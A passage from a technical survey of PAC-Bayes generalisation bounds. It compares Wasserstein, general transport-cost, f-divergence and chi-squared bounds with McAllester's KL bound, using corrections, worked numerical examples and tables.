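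where the residual ε_n is at least 8/ln(3/δ) for every n. The residual does not vanish when Q = P, so even a learner who ignores the data gets a bound of order √(d/n), up to a logarithm. McAllester's bound at Q = P contains no d.

The residual is an artefact of the proof. In the appendix, Haddouche and Guedj divide the error from the covering step by a small quantity that should have cancelled, then enlarge the result by dropping N from a denominator. With the algebra done correctly, the residual goes to zero as n grows. The table compares the printed and corrected versions for d = 10, n = 10,000, R = 1, L = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The correction reduces ε_n from 2.05 to less than 0.005.

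| W1(Q, P) | Bound with slope 2L | Theorem as printed | Theorem with smaller residual | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.126 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.034 |

The same covering gives a plain uniform bound of 0.071, which is smaller than the printed theorem's bound in every row. The slope bound is even smaller, and at W1 = 1 it is one sixth of the bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant.

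These gains disappear once d exceeds n/ln(1 + 2Rn), about 1,000 in this example, because the slope from the covering argument is then larger than the trivial 2L. A model with a million weights would need about 17 million examples for the covering argument to improve on 2L.

### Gaussian distributions and unbounded losses

Gaussians put some mass outside every ball, so Haddouche and Guedj project the prior and the posterior onto a ball and bound the resulting error. They consider Gaussians whose means have length at most M and whose variances in every direction lie between α and β. If the ball's radius R grows like the larger of √(d ln d) and √(ln n), the mass outside it is of order 1/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, extending the result to these Gaussians loosens the bound only slightly, because R enters only through a logarithm and the extra terms are of order 1/n.

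Unbounded losses cost more. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and never exceeds D at h = 0, then inside the ball it is at most D + LR. Dividing the loss by a bound on its range allows the theorem to apply, and multiplying back brings R into the result. When n is larger than d, the bound is of order

√( L·(d^1.5/n)·(1 + W1(Q, P)) + (1 + L²d)·ln(n/δ)/n ),

up to logarithms. Haddouche and Guedj also give a better version with d in place of d^1.5, for an "asymptotic regime" in which d ln d < ln n. This condition means n > d^d. For ten weights it requires more than ten billion examples, and for a hundred weights more than 10^200.

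They describe these as bounds for unbounded and heavy-tailed losses, but the assumptions cap the loss of each fixed hypothesis at D + L‖h‖ on every possible example. The loss is unbounded only as the weights grow, so the theorem, unlike that of Viallard and colleagues, does not cover data on which a fixed predictor occasionally has an enormous loss.

Two further theorems replace the Lipschitz condition with convexity and a Lipschitz gradient. They cover squared error on the whole space, where it is not Lipschitz. Outside the asymptotic regime, however, the bound for an unbounded loss grows to order √(d^2.5/n), where d is the number of weights. For 100 weights, that is order √(100,000/n).

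### From a convergence proof to a generalisation bound

Haddouche and Guedj wanted these bounds so they could use convergence proofs. If an algorithm provably ends near some target, the triangle inequality limits the distance from its output to any distribution near the target. The bound then no longer depends on the starting point.

The target is the Gibbs distribution Q* built from a Gaussian prior P and the training loss, with β as the weight on the loss. Using Q* in place of the prior requires that it depend only weakly on the data. For a convex Lipschitz loss and β of order at most √n, Q* is known to be differentially private, which is enough. Treating Q* as a prior adds a term of order ln n next to ln(1/δ).

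Sampling from Q* can be slow, so the algorithm approximates it by the Gaussian Q̂ with the smallest KL divergence to Q*. Bures-Wasserstein SGD searches for Q̂ among all Gaussians, measuring the distance between them with W2. Let V(h) be β L̂(h) minus the log of the prior density at h. Each step draws one weight vector from the current Gaussian, moves the mean down the gradient of V at that point, and adjusts the covariance using the second derivatives of V there. Each step uses all the training data, so the randomness comes from drawing the weights.

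Marc Lambert and colleagues proved in 2022 that this algorithm converges. If Q̂_k is the Gaussian after k steps of size η, and every second derivative of V is at least α, then

E[W2(Q̂_k, Q̂)²] ≤ exp(−αkη)·W2(Q̂_0, Q̂)² + 36dη/α².

A small η makes the last term small, and enough steps remove the first. With d = 10, α = 1, δ = 0.05 and a start at distance 1, about 126,000 steps bring the output within distance 1 of Q̂ with the probability the theorem needs. The resulting bound on the gap of the output is of order

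√( L·(d/n)·(1 + W1(Q̂, Q*)) + (1 + L² ln n)·ln(n/δ)/n ),

up to logarithms. The initial Gaussian does not appear. Haddouche and Guedj regard this as the first PAC-Bayes explanation of why the result of an optimisation procedure over distributions generalises.

The assumptions are strong. The loss must be convex, Lipschitz and twice differentiable with a Lipschitz gradient, which rules out neural networks, as Haddouche and Guedj say. The theorem also holds only when n > d^d.

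It also sets β to at most 1. Since the prior's variances are at most 1 too, standard inequalities for Gaussians imply that the target Q* is within a Wasserstein distance L of the prior P. The training loss is L-Lipschitz, so the target's training loss is at most L² below the prior's, or 0.01 when L = 0.1. By comparison, the best β in McAllester's bound was about 9,000 at n = 10,000 and a KL divergence of 1,000.

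The convergence proof also contributes less to the bound than it seems to. The distance appears as 1 + W1, so a term of order √(Ld/n) remains even if the algorithm converges perfectly and the approximation is exact. For L up to 1, a uniform bound over the ball that holds nearly all the mass is of the same order in this regime, and it covers every Gaussian in the allowed set, whether or not the algorithm has converged.

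### Smooth losses and the average gap

Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, use a different method to obtain a factor of √(d/n) for the gap averaged over training sets. Their general theorem replaces the KL-type quantity in bounds on the average gap with any strongly convex measure of dependence, roughly one that curves upwards at least as fast as a squared distance. One such measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions after adding Gaussian noise of width σ to the weights. The noise makes this divergence finite even for Dirac distributions, and the formula for the KL divergence between Gaussians of equal width shows that it is at most W2²/(2σ²).

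The loss must then be smooth enough for the noise not to matter. Lugosi and Neu assume that the loss has derivatives of every order, all at most β in size (this β is unrelated to the one in the Gibbs distribution). Noise of width σ in d dimensions moves the weights by about σ√d, and their estimate of the effect is the sum of (σ√d)^j·β over all orders j. The sum is finite only if σ√d is below 1, so they set σ = 1/(2√d). The noisy KL divergence is then at most 2d·W2², which is how the dimension enters. With Q_S the posterior for training set S and P̄ the average posterior, their result is

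|E[Δ(Q_S)]| ≤ √( 8βd·E[W2(Q_S, P̄)²] / n ).

(The β should probably be squared. Doubling the loss doubles both the gap and β, but raises this expression only by a factor of √2.)

Unlike the bound in Haddouche and Guedj's printed theorem, this bound is zero when the posterior does not depend on the data, and it grows in proportion to the distance. For one pass of stochastic gradient descent over the data with step size 1/n, it gives a rate of √(d/n). Lugosi and Neu note that the earlier W1 bounds on the average gap need only bounded first derivatives, but that it is unclear whether those bounds shrink with n in general.

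They left open whether their method gives high-probability bounds and whether the factor d can be removed. Amit and colleagues address the first question with their theorem for uniformly converging gradients, but say the general problem is still open.

### Why the dimension has to enter

Haddouche and Guedj ask whether covering numbers, which bring d into their bounds, are essential to Wasserstein PAC-Bayes theory. For general Lipschitz losses, some dependence on d is unavoidable. Suppose a theorem says that, with high probability, every posterior satisfies

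Δ(Q) ≤ a_n·W1(Q, P) + b_n,

where a_n and b_n go to zero as n grows. Let Q be a Dirac distribution on h. If H lies in a ball of radius R, then W1(Q, P) is at most 2R, so Δ(h) ≤ 2R·a_n + b_n for every h at once. The theorem is therefore a uniform convergence bound. The same argument works if the right-hand side sits under a square root. Where uniform convergence fails, no such theorem can be true.

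Uniform convergence fails for Lipschitz losses, even convex ones, unless n grows with d. In *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed that some convex problems are learnable although the training loss does not converge uniformly to the risk. In their examples, uniform convergence requires n to grow at least logarithmically with d. Vitaly Feldman's *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016) raised this requirement to linear growth in d.

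A construction with linear growth is short enough to give here. In d dimensions one can find at least 2^(d/6) unit vectors such that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Let each example z be a random subset that includes each vector with probability 1/2, and let

ℓ(h, z) = L·max(0, (the largest v·h over v in z) − 1/2).

This loss is convex and L-Lipschitz. When h is one of the vectors v, the loss is L/2 if z contains v and 0 otherwise, so the risk of v is L/4. The chance that none of the n examples contains v is 2^(−n). If d/6 is slightly larger than n, some vector almost certainly appears in no example. That vector has zero training loss and a gap of L/4, although it is only distance 1 from the origin, where the gap is zero. With 10,000 examples, 61,000 weights are enough for this to happen.

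The covering argument gives a matching upper bound up to a logarithm, since its slope becomes small once n is well above d ln(1 + 2Rn). For general Lipschitz losses, the Wasserstein term can therefore shrink only when there are at least about as many examples as weights. Linear regression is an exception because its gap converges uniformly at a rate that does not depend on d, so the Dirac argument does not force the bound to depend on d.

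Regularised methods avoid the bad vector, and *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* notes that other approaches solve these convex problems with a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. But minimising the training loss can still select the bad vector, because it attains the minimum. *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that every exact minimiser reaches error ε with about d/ε + 1/ε² examples, up to logarithms, whereas uniform convergence can require about d/ε². A theorem that covers every Dirac distribution can therefore require up to 1/ε times as much data as training does.

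*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a harsher example, with a dimension that grows only linearly in n. In its construction, every solution whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum fails to generalise. But every convex problem of this kind has a solution within order n^(−1/2) of the minimum that generalises. With 10,000 examples, these tolerances are about 0.000001 and 0.01. Stopping early or adding a penalty finds the second kind of solution, but a bound that holds for all Dirac posteriors and uses only their distance from the prior gives no way to distinguish the two kinds.

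The KL bound does not contain d explicitly, and the Dirac argument does not apply to it because it is infinite for a Dirac posterior under any continuous prior. But it still depends on d when the posterior concentrates around a point. In the construction above, any two vectors are at least 1 apart, so balls of radius just under 1/2 around them do not overlap. The vector that the examples missed is equally likely to be any of the 2^(d/6), so the prior typically gives its ball a probability of at most about 2^(−d/6). A posterior confined to that ball has a KL divergence of at least about (d/6) ln 2. For 61,000 weights, this is about 7,000, and McAllester's bound is 0.59.

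A posterior that stays broad in most directions avoids this large KL divergence, as in Dziugaite and Roy's network. But two Gaussians of equal width σ whose means are 1 apart have a KL divergence of 1/(2σ²). Keeping the noise shorter than 1/2 in d dimensions requires σ to be about 1/(2√d), which makes the divergence 2d, the same factor that Lugosi and Neu found for smooth losses.

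## Bounds with general transport costs

The Wasserstein bounds above charge for moving probability in proportion to the distance moved. Beck and colleagues allow any charge. A cost function c(h, h′) ≥ 0 sets the price of moving a unit of probability from h′ to h, and the transport cost between the posterior and the prior is

OT_c(Q, P) = the smallest value of E[c(h, h′)] over all couplings of Q and P.

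If c is the distance, the optimal transport cost is W1. If c is 1 for any two different hypotheses and 0 otherwise, it is total variation. If c is the distance raised to the power p, it is W_p^p, the p-th power of the Wasserstein-p distance.

### The regularity condition

The theorem needs a constant Cₙ such that, for almost every training set and all pairs of hypotheses,

Δ(h)² − Δ(h′)² ≤ Cₙ·c(h, h′).

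For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

Δ(Q) ≤ √( Cₙ·OT_c(Q, P) + ln(n/δ)/(2(n−1)) ).

Beck and colleagues derive this from Kantorovich duality. The duality states that OT_c is the largest value of E_Q[f] + E_P[g] over bounded functions with f(h) + g(h′) ≤ c(h, h′) for all pairs. The regularity condition makes f = Δ²/Cₙ and g = −Δ²/Cₙ an allowed pair, so

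E_Q[Δ²] ≤ E_P[Δ²] + Cₙ·OT_c(Q, P).

The proof uses only the easy direction of the duality, which follows in one line from averaging the condition over the optimal coupling. The remaining steps are McAllester's.

The theorem does not guarantee a useful Cₙ. The learner has to find one for each combination of loss, hypothesis set and cost, and the bound shrinks with more data only if Cₙ does.

### What the cost adds to an integral probability metric

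Beck and colleagues argue that transport costs capture a notion of closeness that IPMs do not, because the learner states the cost directly instead of encoding it in a class of functions. But the regularity condition already defines such a class. Let F contain every function f with f(h) − f(h′) ≤ c(h, h′) for all pairs. The condition puts Δ²/Cₙ in F, so the template of Amit and colleagues applies with the IPM for F. For any f in F and any coupling,

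E_Q[f] − E_P[f] = E[f(h) − f(h′)] ≤ E[c(h, h′)].

The IPM is therefore never larger than OT_c, and the IPM bound is never worse. (If c is not symmetric, the IPM needs a one-sided definition, which changes nothing in the proof.)

The two differ when moving through a chain of intermediate hypotheses has a lower total cost than moving directly. Summing the condition over the steps of a chain from h′ to h shows that Δ(h)² − Δ(h′)² is at most Cₙ times the chain's total cost. The condition therefore also holds with c replaced by the lowest total cost of any chain, which is at most c and obeys the triangle inequality.

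Suppose a single weight can be any whole number from 0 to 100, and the transport cost is squared distance. Moving all the mass directly from 0 to 100 costs 10,000, but moving it in a hundred steps of length 1 costs 100 in total. The published bound uses 10,000, and the IPM bound uses 100.

If c obeys the triangle inequality, chains do not lower the transport cost and the two bounds coincide. Every concave function of distance meets this condition. For those costs, *A quantitative theory for the continuity equation* (2016), a paper on differential equations, uses duality to express the transport cost as an IPM over functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the new metric. The framework's advantage over IPMs is therefore convenience, since a cost is often easier to choose than a class of functions, and on a finite set linear programming can find an optimal coupling.

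### Wasserstein-p with p above 1

For the Wasserstein-p bound, Beck and colleagues assume that

|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)| ≤ G·‖h − h′‖^p

for every example z, where ℓ is the loss and G a constant. For p = 1 this is the usual Lipschitz condition. For p > 1 it is far more restrictive than it looks.

Suppose H is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Cut a line of length r into N equal steps. The loss changes by at most G(r/N)^p on each step, so over the whole line it changes by at most

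N·G·(r/N)^p = G·r^p / N^(p−1).

Since N can be arbitrarily large, the change is zero. On each example, all hypotheses then have the same loss, so there is nothing to learn. The same holds for any set in which every two points are joined by a curve of finite length.

For p > 1, the theorem is nontrivial only if H has gaps, as a grid does, and even then it is no better than the W1 version. On a one-dimensional grid with spacing a, a loss with Lipschitz constant L changes by La between some pair of neighbours, so G must be at least L·a^(1−p). A move of k steps then contributes at least k^(p−1) times as much to the bound as it does under W1. With a spacing of 0.01 and p = 2, a move of distance 1 contributes at least 100 times as much.

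A bound in terms of W2 doesn't need this assumption, because W1 is never larger than W2. Lugosi and Neu had already used W2 to bound the average gap when Beck and colleagues wrote that W1 was the only transport distance with proven generalisation guarantees so far. *PAC-Bayesian Transportation Bound* (2019) also uses W2. It moves the posterior continuously along a path, bounds how fast the gap can change at each moment, and adds up the changes. If the path has bounded length in W2, this gives a bound of order √(d/n) in the worst case.

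### How fast the bound falls

The W_p bound also shrinks slowly. Amit and colleagues obtained a coefficient of order 1/n by controlling both factors of Δ(h)² − Δ(h′)², the difference of the two gaps and their sum. The W_p theorem controls only the difference. Beck and colleagues bound the slope s of the gap by an entropy integral, which measures how many functions are needed to approximate all the loss differences, and use s as Cₙ. The coefficient should be 2s, since the sum can be as large as 2. A second version, for finite dimensions, controls only the sum. It uses a covering argument to show that the gap is at most u everywhere, but bounds the slope by the worst case, 2G.

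Either way, Cₙ is of order 1/√n, so for a fixed distance the bound falls as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their theorem for linear regression, by contrast, controls both factors. With inputs of length at most 1/2, targets between −1/2 and 1/2, weights in the unit ball, W1 = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.040 for 10,000 examples and 0.010 for 160,000.

The W_p theorem could achieve the faster rate under its own assumptions. If the slope is at most s and H has diameter D, the gap at any hypothesis exceeds the gap at one fixed hypothesis by at most s·D^p, so u is of order 1/√n too. A lemma in the same paper then gives Cₙ = 2us for any increasing cost.

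The table compares the options for a class of 10,000 hypotheses with p = 1, G = 0.1, W1 = 1 and δ = 0.05. The second column uses the corrected constant 2s. The slope bound comes from the previous section and doesn't square the gap.

| Examples n | W_p theorem | Cₙ = 2us | Slope bound | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.118 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 160,000 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
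| 2,560,000 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The finite-dimensional version is also weaker than simpler bounds for p = 1, where its main term is √(4Gu·W1). When G·W1 is at most u/2, the basic inequality with slope 2G gives a smaller bound. When G·W1 is larger, the square root exceeds u, so the uniform bound is smaller. As explained earlier, and as *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) also points out, a bound that uses the worst-case slope can never improve on the guarantee for the prior itself. This version can therefore justify moving away from the prior only where plain uniform convergence already gives a better bound.

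The entropy-integral version is more useful at p = 1. The integral can be infinite if the loss is only Lipschitz. But if H is convex and the gradient of the loss varies smoothly enough, Beck and colleagues show that s is of order √(d/n), without the ln n factor that appears in Haddouche and Guedj's covering argument.

### Concave costs

A concave transport cost is lower per unit of distance for long moves than for short ones. Beck and colleagues consider φ(r) = r^α with α at most 1, φ(r) = ln(1 + r) and φ(r) = 1 − exp(−r), where r is the distance.

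Their linear-regression theorem covers all of them. The inputs have length at most R, the targets are at most Y in size, the weights lie in a ball of radius B, and the loss is half the squared error, which must stay below 1. Simplified, the coefficient of the transport cost is

Cₙ = (2B/φ(2B))·R(BR + Y)³·(1 + √(2 ln(12/δ)))²/n.

(The printed theorem omits the 2 under the root, although the proof includes it.) As noted earlier, Cₙ does not contain d.

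The factor 2B/φ(2B) cancels any benefit from concavity. Hypotheses are at most 2B apart, and on that range a concave φ lies on or above the straight line from 0 to φ(2B). So (2B/φ(2B))·φ(r) is at least r, and the theorem is always tightest for φ(r) = r, which gives W1. For example, with B = 1, (2B/φ(2B))·φ(r) is 1.26 at r = 1 if φ(r) = ln(1 + r), and 0.14 at r = 0.01 if φ(r) = √r.

Concave costs can help if they are derived from the gap instead of from the linear case. If the gap Δ is at most u in absolute value and has slope at most s, then Δ² differs between two hypotheses at distance r by at most 2usr, and also by at most u². The smaller of these two bounds is a concave cost that grows in proportion to distance and then stays constant, and 1 − exp(−r) is a smooth version of it.

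Let u = 0.1, s = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the prior and posterior don't overlap. The optimal transport plan moves 90% of the mass by 0.1 and the rest by 100. The W1 bound is 0.144, mostly because of the 10% of the mass that moves by 100, and the TV bound is 0.103, because all the mass moves. The bound with the capped cost is 0.043. Concave costs are also the natural choice for a loss such as |h·x − y|^α with α below 1, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

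### Total variation through Rademacher complexity

For the cost that is 1 between any two different hypotheses, the condition only requires that Δ² never vary by more than Cₙ. Uniform convergence is enough, with Cₙ = u², and the result is the TV bound of Amit and colleagues. Beck and colleagues supply u from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses can match random noise. Give each example a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the hypothesis whose losses correlate best with the signs. The average of this best correlation is the Rademacher complexity ℜ, and

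u = 2ℜ + √( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

This can be much smaller than a VC bound, because ℜ depends on the size of the weights and not directly on their number. For linear predictors with a 1-Lipschitz loss and weight and input vectors of length at most 1, ℜ is at most 1/√n in any dimension. With 10,000 examples, u is 0.035, and the TV bound is smaller only when TV is below about 0.47.

### The experiments

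Beck and colleagues compare the distances used in McAllester-style bounds. They start with linear regression with two weights, restricted to a grid in [−1, 1]². The targets come from a linear model with weights w = (0.5, −0.5), plus noise, and the prior and posterior are Gaussians rounded to the grid.

At larger widths the KL bound was tighter. At small widths the transport bounds stayed meaningful while the KL term grew rapidly, and at σ = 0.05 and below its computed value was infinite. Beck and colleagues attribute this to floating-point overflow, since the true value is finite. For two Gaussians of width 0.05 with means 1 apart, the KL divergence is about 200, and McAllester's bound for 10,000 examples is 0.10.

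Mixing a broad distribution into the prior, as described earlier, would also tighten the KL bound here. On a grid of 10,000 points, giving a uniform distribution 1% of the prior's weight keeps the KL divergence to at most about 13.8 for every posterior, so the bound is at most 0.036.

Beck and colleagues also report that the bounds generally improved as the cost became more concave, and suggest that such costs suit posteriors far from the prior. But ln(1 + r) and 1 − exp(−r) are smaller than r at every positive distance, so the bound falls automatically unless Cₙ rises to compensate, as the condition usually requires. They do not report the constants behind the plots, but they do report that all the bounds shrink like √(ln(n)/n), which is consistent with a Cₙ of order 1/n but not with the W_p theorem.

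The second task is to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in the Pendigits dataset. Beck and colleagues used 40% of the data to train a small network and the prior, 30% for the bound and 30% for testing. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the first classifier's weights, and the posterior is the same Gaussian moved a fraction t of the way towards weights trained on the second part of the data. The KL divergence grows as t² and the Wasserstein distance as t. The transport bounds were tighter than the KL bound only from about t = 0.8.

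This task uses the 0-1 loss, for which the regularity condition holds only for TV. An arbitrarily small move of the boundary across one training example changes the training error by 1/n but hardly changes the true error, so Δ² jumps over arbitrarily small distances. W1 and all the concave costs above go to zero with distance, so no finite Cₙ satisfies the condition for them. According to the paper's appendix, uniform convergence alone verifies the condition only for TV, and other costs need extra assumptions such as a differentiable loss. The plotted curves for those costs are therefore not proven bounds.

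The TV curve is valid, but its height and the crossover at 0.8 depend on the unspecified constant in the VC theorem. The full dataset has about 2,100 examples of the two digits, which leaves at most about 630 for the bound. For a classifier with only ten parameters, the textbook VC bound used earlier gives u = 0.45, and McAllester's bound exceeds the TV bound only once the KL divergence reaches about 250. At that point the uniform bound alone is lower than the TV bound, as in the earlier comparison of Gaussians of equal width.

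An experiment in the appendix uses 200 linear classifiers, trained on separate data, to predict incomes in the Adult census dataset. The loss is a clipped margin loss, which is Lipschitz, so distance-based costs are valid. The prior spreads a fraction η of its mass over all 200 classifiers and puts the rest on the best k, with η as small as 10^(−100) or exactly zero. KL is infinite when η = 0 and k is below 200.

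Otherwise KL can loosen the bound only by a limited amount, because it is at most ln(200/η). With 35% of the dataset's 45,222 complete records, McAllester's bound is at most 0.025 for η = 0.1 and 0.089 for η = 10^(−100). A plain uniform bound over 200 classifiers is 0.016, so none of these distances could improve much on it.

### Sensitivity without probability

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) applies a transport distance to the data instead of the predictors. It bounds the worst expected loss over all data distributions within a given W1 distance of the training distribution. This accounts for changes in the controller's conditions since training, but it does not replace the divergence between posterior and prior.

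The approach in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) is more closely related, and Beck and colleagues cite it for its similar assumptions. Raginsky and Recht object that nobody can verify that data are independent draws from a fixed source, so they start with two arbitrary datasets, one for training and one for evaluation. Let m(h) be the loss of h on the evaluation set minus its loss on the training set. They ask how sensitive the trained predictor is to swapping one dataset for the other.

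Suppose that near its minimiser h_in, the training loss rises by at least a·r² at distance r, and that m, the difference between the training and evaluation losses, changes by at most κ per unit of distance. Suppose also that the minimiser h_out of the evaluation loss lies in this region, at distance r from h_in. The training loss at h_out then exceeds its minimum by at least a·r². This excess is also at most κ·r, because h_out does at least as well as h_in on the evaluation set and m changes by at most κ·r between them. Therefore r ≤ κ/a, and this bound is deterministic.

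Under smoothness assumptions, they also show that the loss of h_in on the evaluation set exceeds the best possible loss there by at most (M/(2α²))·‖g‖², where M limits how fast the gradient changes, α measures how quickly the gradient grows away from the minimisers, and g is the difference between the two gradients at h_out.

Only the last step uses probability. If the evaluation set is the whole population, h_out is fixed in advance and g is an average of n independent vectors. If the gradients also have length at most 1, the average excess loss is at most M/(2α²n), which is 0.005 for M = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, because the gradients have to agree at only one hypothesis, whereas a transport bound for all posteriors must control the gap between every pair of hypotheses. However, the argument needs curvature around the minimiser and covers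 only predictors that minimise the training loss.

Their result for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, needs no such curvature constant. It bounds the fraction of mistakes made when each example is left out in turn and classified by a machine trained on the rest. For any separable dataset of n examples, this fraction is at most R²‖w‖²/n, where R is the length of the longest input and w is the weight vector trained on all the data. For inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 1%. If the examples are independent, the average fraction of mistakes over datasets equals the expected error of a classifier trained on n − 1 examples.

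Raginsky and Recht say that PAC-Bayes bounds do not translate easily into this form, and the exponential moment in McAllester's proof is indeed an average over random training sets. But the transport step does translate, because m(Q) ≤ m(P) + Lip(m)·W1(Q, P) holds for any two datasets, where Lip(m) is the Lipschitz constant of m. Only the sizes of m(P) and Lip(m) depend on how the data arose.

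## Divergences that stay close to KL or combine it with Wasserstein

Several replacements for the KL divergence keep most of McAllester's proof. Some use another function of the density ratio, and others use the KL divergence for only part of the change from the prior to the posterior.

### Other functions of the density ratio

The f-divergences, the family that contains both KL and TV, have the form D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(dQ/dP)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Each one has its own change of measure, which Picard-Weibel and Guedj (2022), in *On change of measure inequalities for f-divergences*, obtain from a single inequality. Let f*(t) be the largest value of xt − f(x) over x ≥ 0. By definition xt ≤ f(x) + f*(t), so setting x = dQ/dP(h) and t = g(h) and averaging over the prior gives

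E_Q[g] ≤ D_f(Q‖P) + E_P[f*(g)].

If f(x) = x ln x, then f*(t) = exp(t − 1), and adding the best constant to g turns this into the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. If f(x) = x² − 1, the divergence is the chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P), and f* grows only like t²/4. The bound then requires the gap to have a finite variance under the prior instead of a finite exponential moment. Picard-Weibel and Guedj also prove that any bound that adds a multiple of D_f and holds for every Q requires a finite average of f*, so a KL bound of this form requires a finite exponential moment.

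| Divergence | f(x) | What g must satisfy under the prior | Posterior mass where the prior has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | x ln x | finite exponential moment | infinite |
| Power, p > 1 | x^p − 1 | finite moment of order p/(p−1) | infinite |
| χ² | x² − 1 | finite variance | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √x | bounded above | can be finite |
| Reverse KL, KL(P‖Q) | −ln x | bounded above | can be finite |
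| Total variation | \|x − 1\|/2 | bounded above | finite |

The last two columns both depend on how fast f grows. If f(x)/x stays bounded as x grows, the posterior can put a little mass outside the prior's support with only a small increase in the divergence. That mass could be on a hypothesis with an enormous gap, so the bound can hold only if the gap has an upper limit. If f(x)/x grows without limit, the gap may be unbounded, but any mass outside the support makes the divergence infinite. No f-divergence therefore allows both unbounded gaps and a Dirac posterior under a continuous prior.

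### What the chi-squared divergence buys

In *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data*, Alquier and Guedj (2016) use power divergences for heavy-tailed losses. Take p > 1 and q = p/(p−1). Hölder's inequality gives

E_Q|Δ| = E_P[ |Δ|·dQ/dP ] ≤ (E_P|Δ|^q)^(1/q) · (E_P[(dQ/dP)^p])^(1/p).

The first factor does not contain Q, so Markov's inequality over training sets limits it for all posteriors at once. For p = q = 2 the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

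|Δ(Q)| ≤ √( s²·(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) / (nδ) ),

where s² is the variance of the loss, averaged over the prior. The loss may be unbounded. The examples may even depend on one another, as in a time series, provided that the dependence fades fast enough. Alquier and Guedj believe theirs is the first PAC bound for time series that needs neither a bounded loss nor exponential moments.

They extended a proof for bounded losses from *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2016). The Rényi divergence of order α is ln E_P[(dQ/dP)^α]/(α−1), which tends to the KL divergence as α goes to 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), so the χ² and Rényi versions are the same inequality on different scales. The inequality still requires Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, a condition that *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026)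 lists when it restates the Rényi version.

The χ² bound is weak because 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, by Jensen's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, s² is at most 1/4, and with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.022 when Q = P. It reaches 1, and becomes vacuous, when 1 + χ² = 2,000. If Q is the prior restricted to a smaller set, this happens at a KL divergence of 7.6, where McAllester's bound is 0.031. For two Gaussians of equal width, 1 + χ² = e^(2KL), so it happens at a KL divergence of 3.8. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the χ² bound by 7.

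This gets worse as the dimension d grows. Alquier and Guedj consider a posterior that keeps only hypotheses whose training loss is within γ of the minimum, and assume that the prior gives this set a probability of at least γ^d. With d = 10 and the same n and δ, the best choice is γ = 0.69, and their bound allows the risk to exceed the lowest training loss by up to 0.83. These figures include an exponent of 1/q that is missing from the rate in the paper. With γ = 0.01, McAllester's theorem limits the excess to 0.064.

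Losses with lighter tails allow a larger q, which moves the divergence towards KL. For sub-Gaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a uniform prior over K hypotheses, the best q gives a bound only √e, or 1.65, times the usual union bound. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) keeps χ² but improves the dependence on δ, with a bound of order √(ln(1/δ)/n)·(χ²)^(1/4) for bounded losses. For two Gaussians with a KL divergence of 50, the factor (χ²)^(1/4) is still e^25.

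Heavy tails alone are not a sufficient reason to give up KL. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) proves a KL bound for any non-negative loss whose average square is at most M for every hypothesis:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn) + λM/2,

with λ fixed in advance. The proof relies on the same property of non-negative losses as the heavy-tailed Wasserstein bounds. For M = 1, a KL divergence of 1,000 and the best λ, the bound on the gap is 0.45, where the χ² bound would contain a factor of at least e^500. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, assume only a bounded variance and obtain an exponentially better dependence than earlier bounds on both δ and the divergence. The χ² bound remains useful for dependent data, or when the variance is finite on average under the prior but not for every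 hypothesis.

Recent work in this line applies the data-processing inequality to events. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses inequalities of the form

Q(E) ≤ ( e^(D_α(Q‖P)) · P(E) )^((α−1)/α),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence. If an event has prior probability e^(−100) and the divergence of order 2 is 50, its posterior probability is at most e^(−25). *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives tighter inequalities for several divergences and applies them to sub-Gaussian losses. Its PAC-Bayes bound compares the posterior with the average posterior over all training sets, which a learner cannot compute.

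### A divergence smaller than KL

Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues (2024) show in *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* that KL is not the best choice even for bounded losses and independent examples. McAllester's proof bounds the average of Δ² and then takes a square root, which makes the bound loose when most of the posterior matches the prior. Suppose 1% of the posterior's mass lies in a region of prior probability e^(−k), and the rest follows the prior. Hypotheses in that region can have gaps of about √(k/(2n)), so the region adds about 0.01·√(k/(2n)) to the average gap. The KL divergence is about 0.01k, so McAllester's bound allows √(0.01k/(2n)), ten times as much.

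Kuzborskij and colleagues work with Δ instead of Δ² and write r for the density ratio dQ/dP. Since r averages 1 under the prior,

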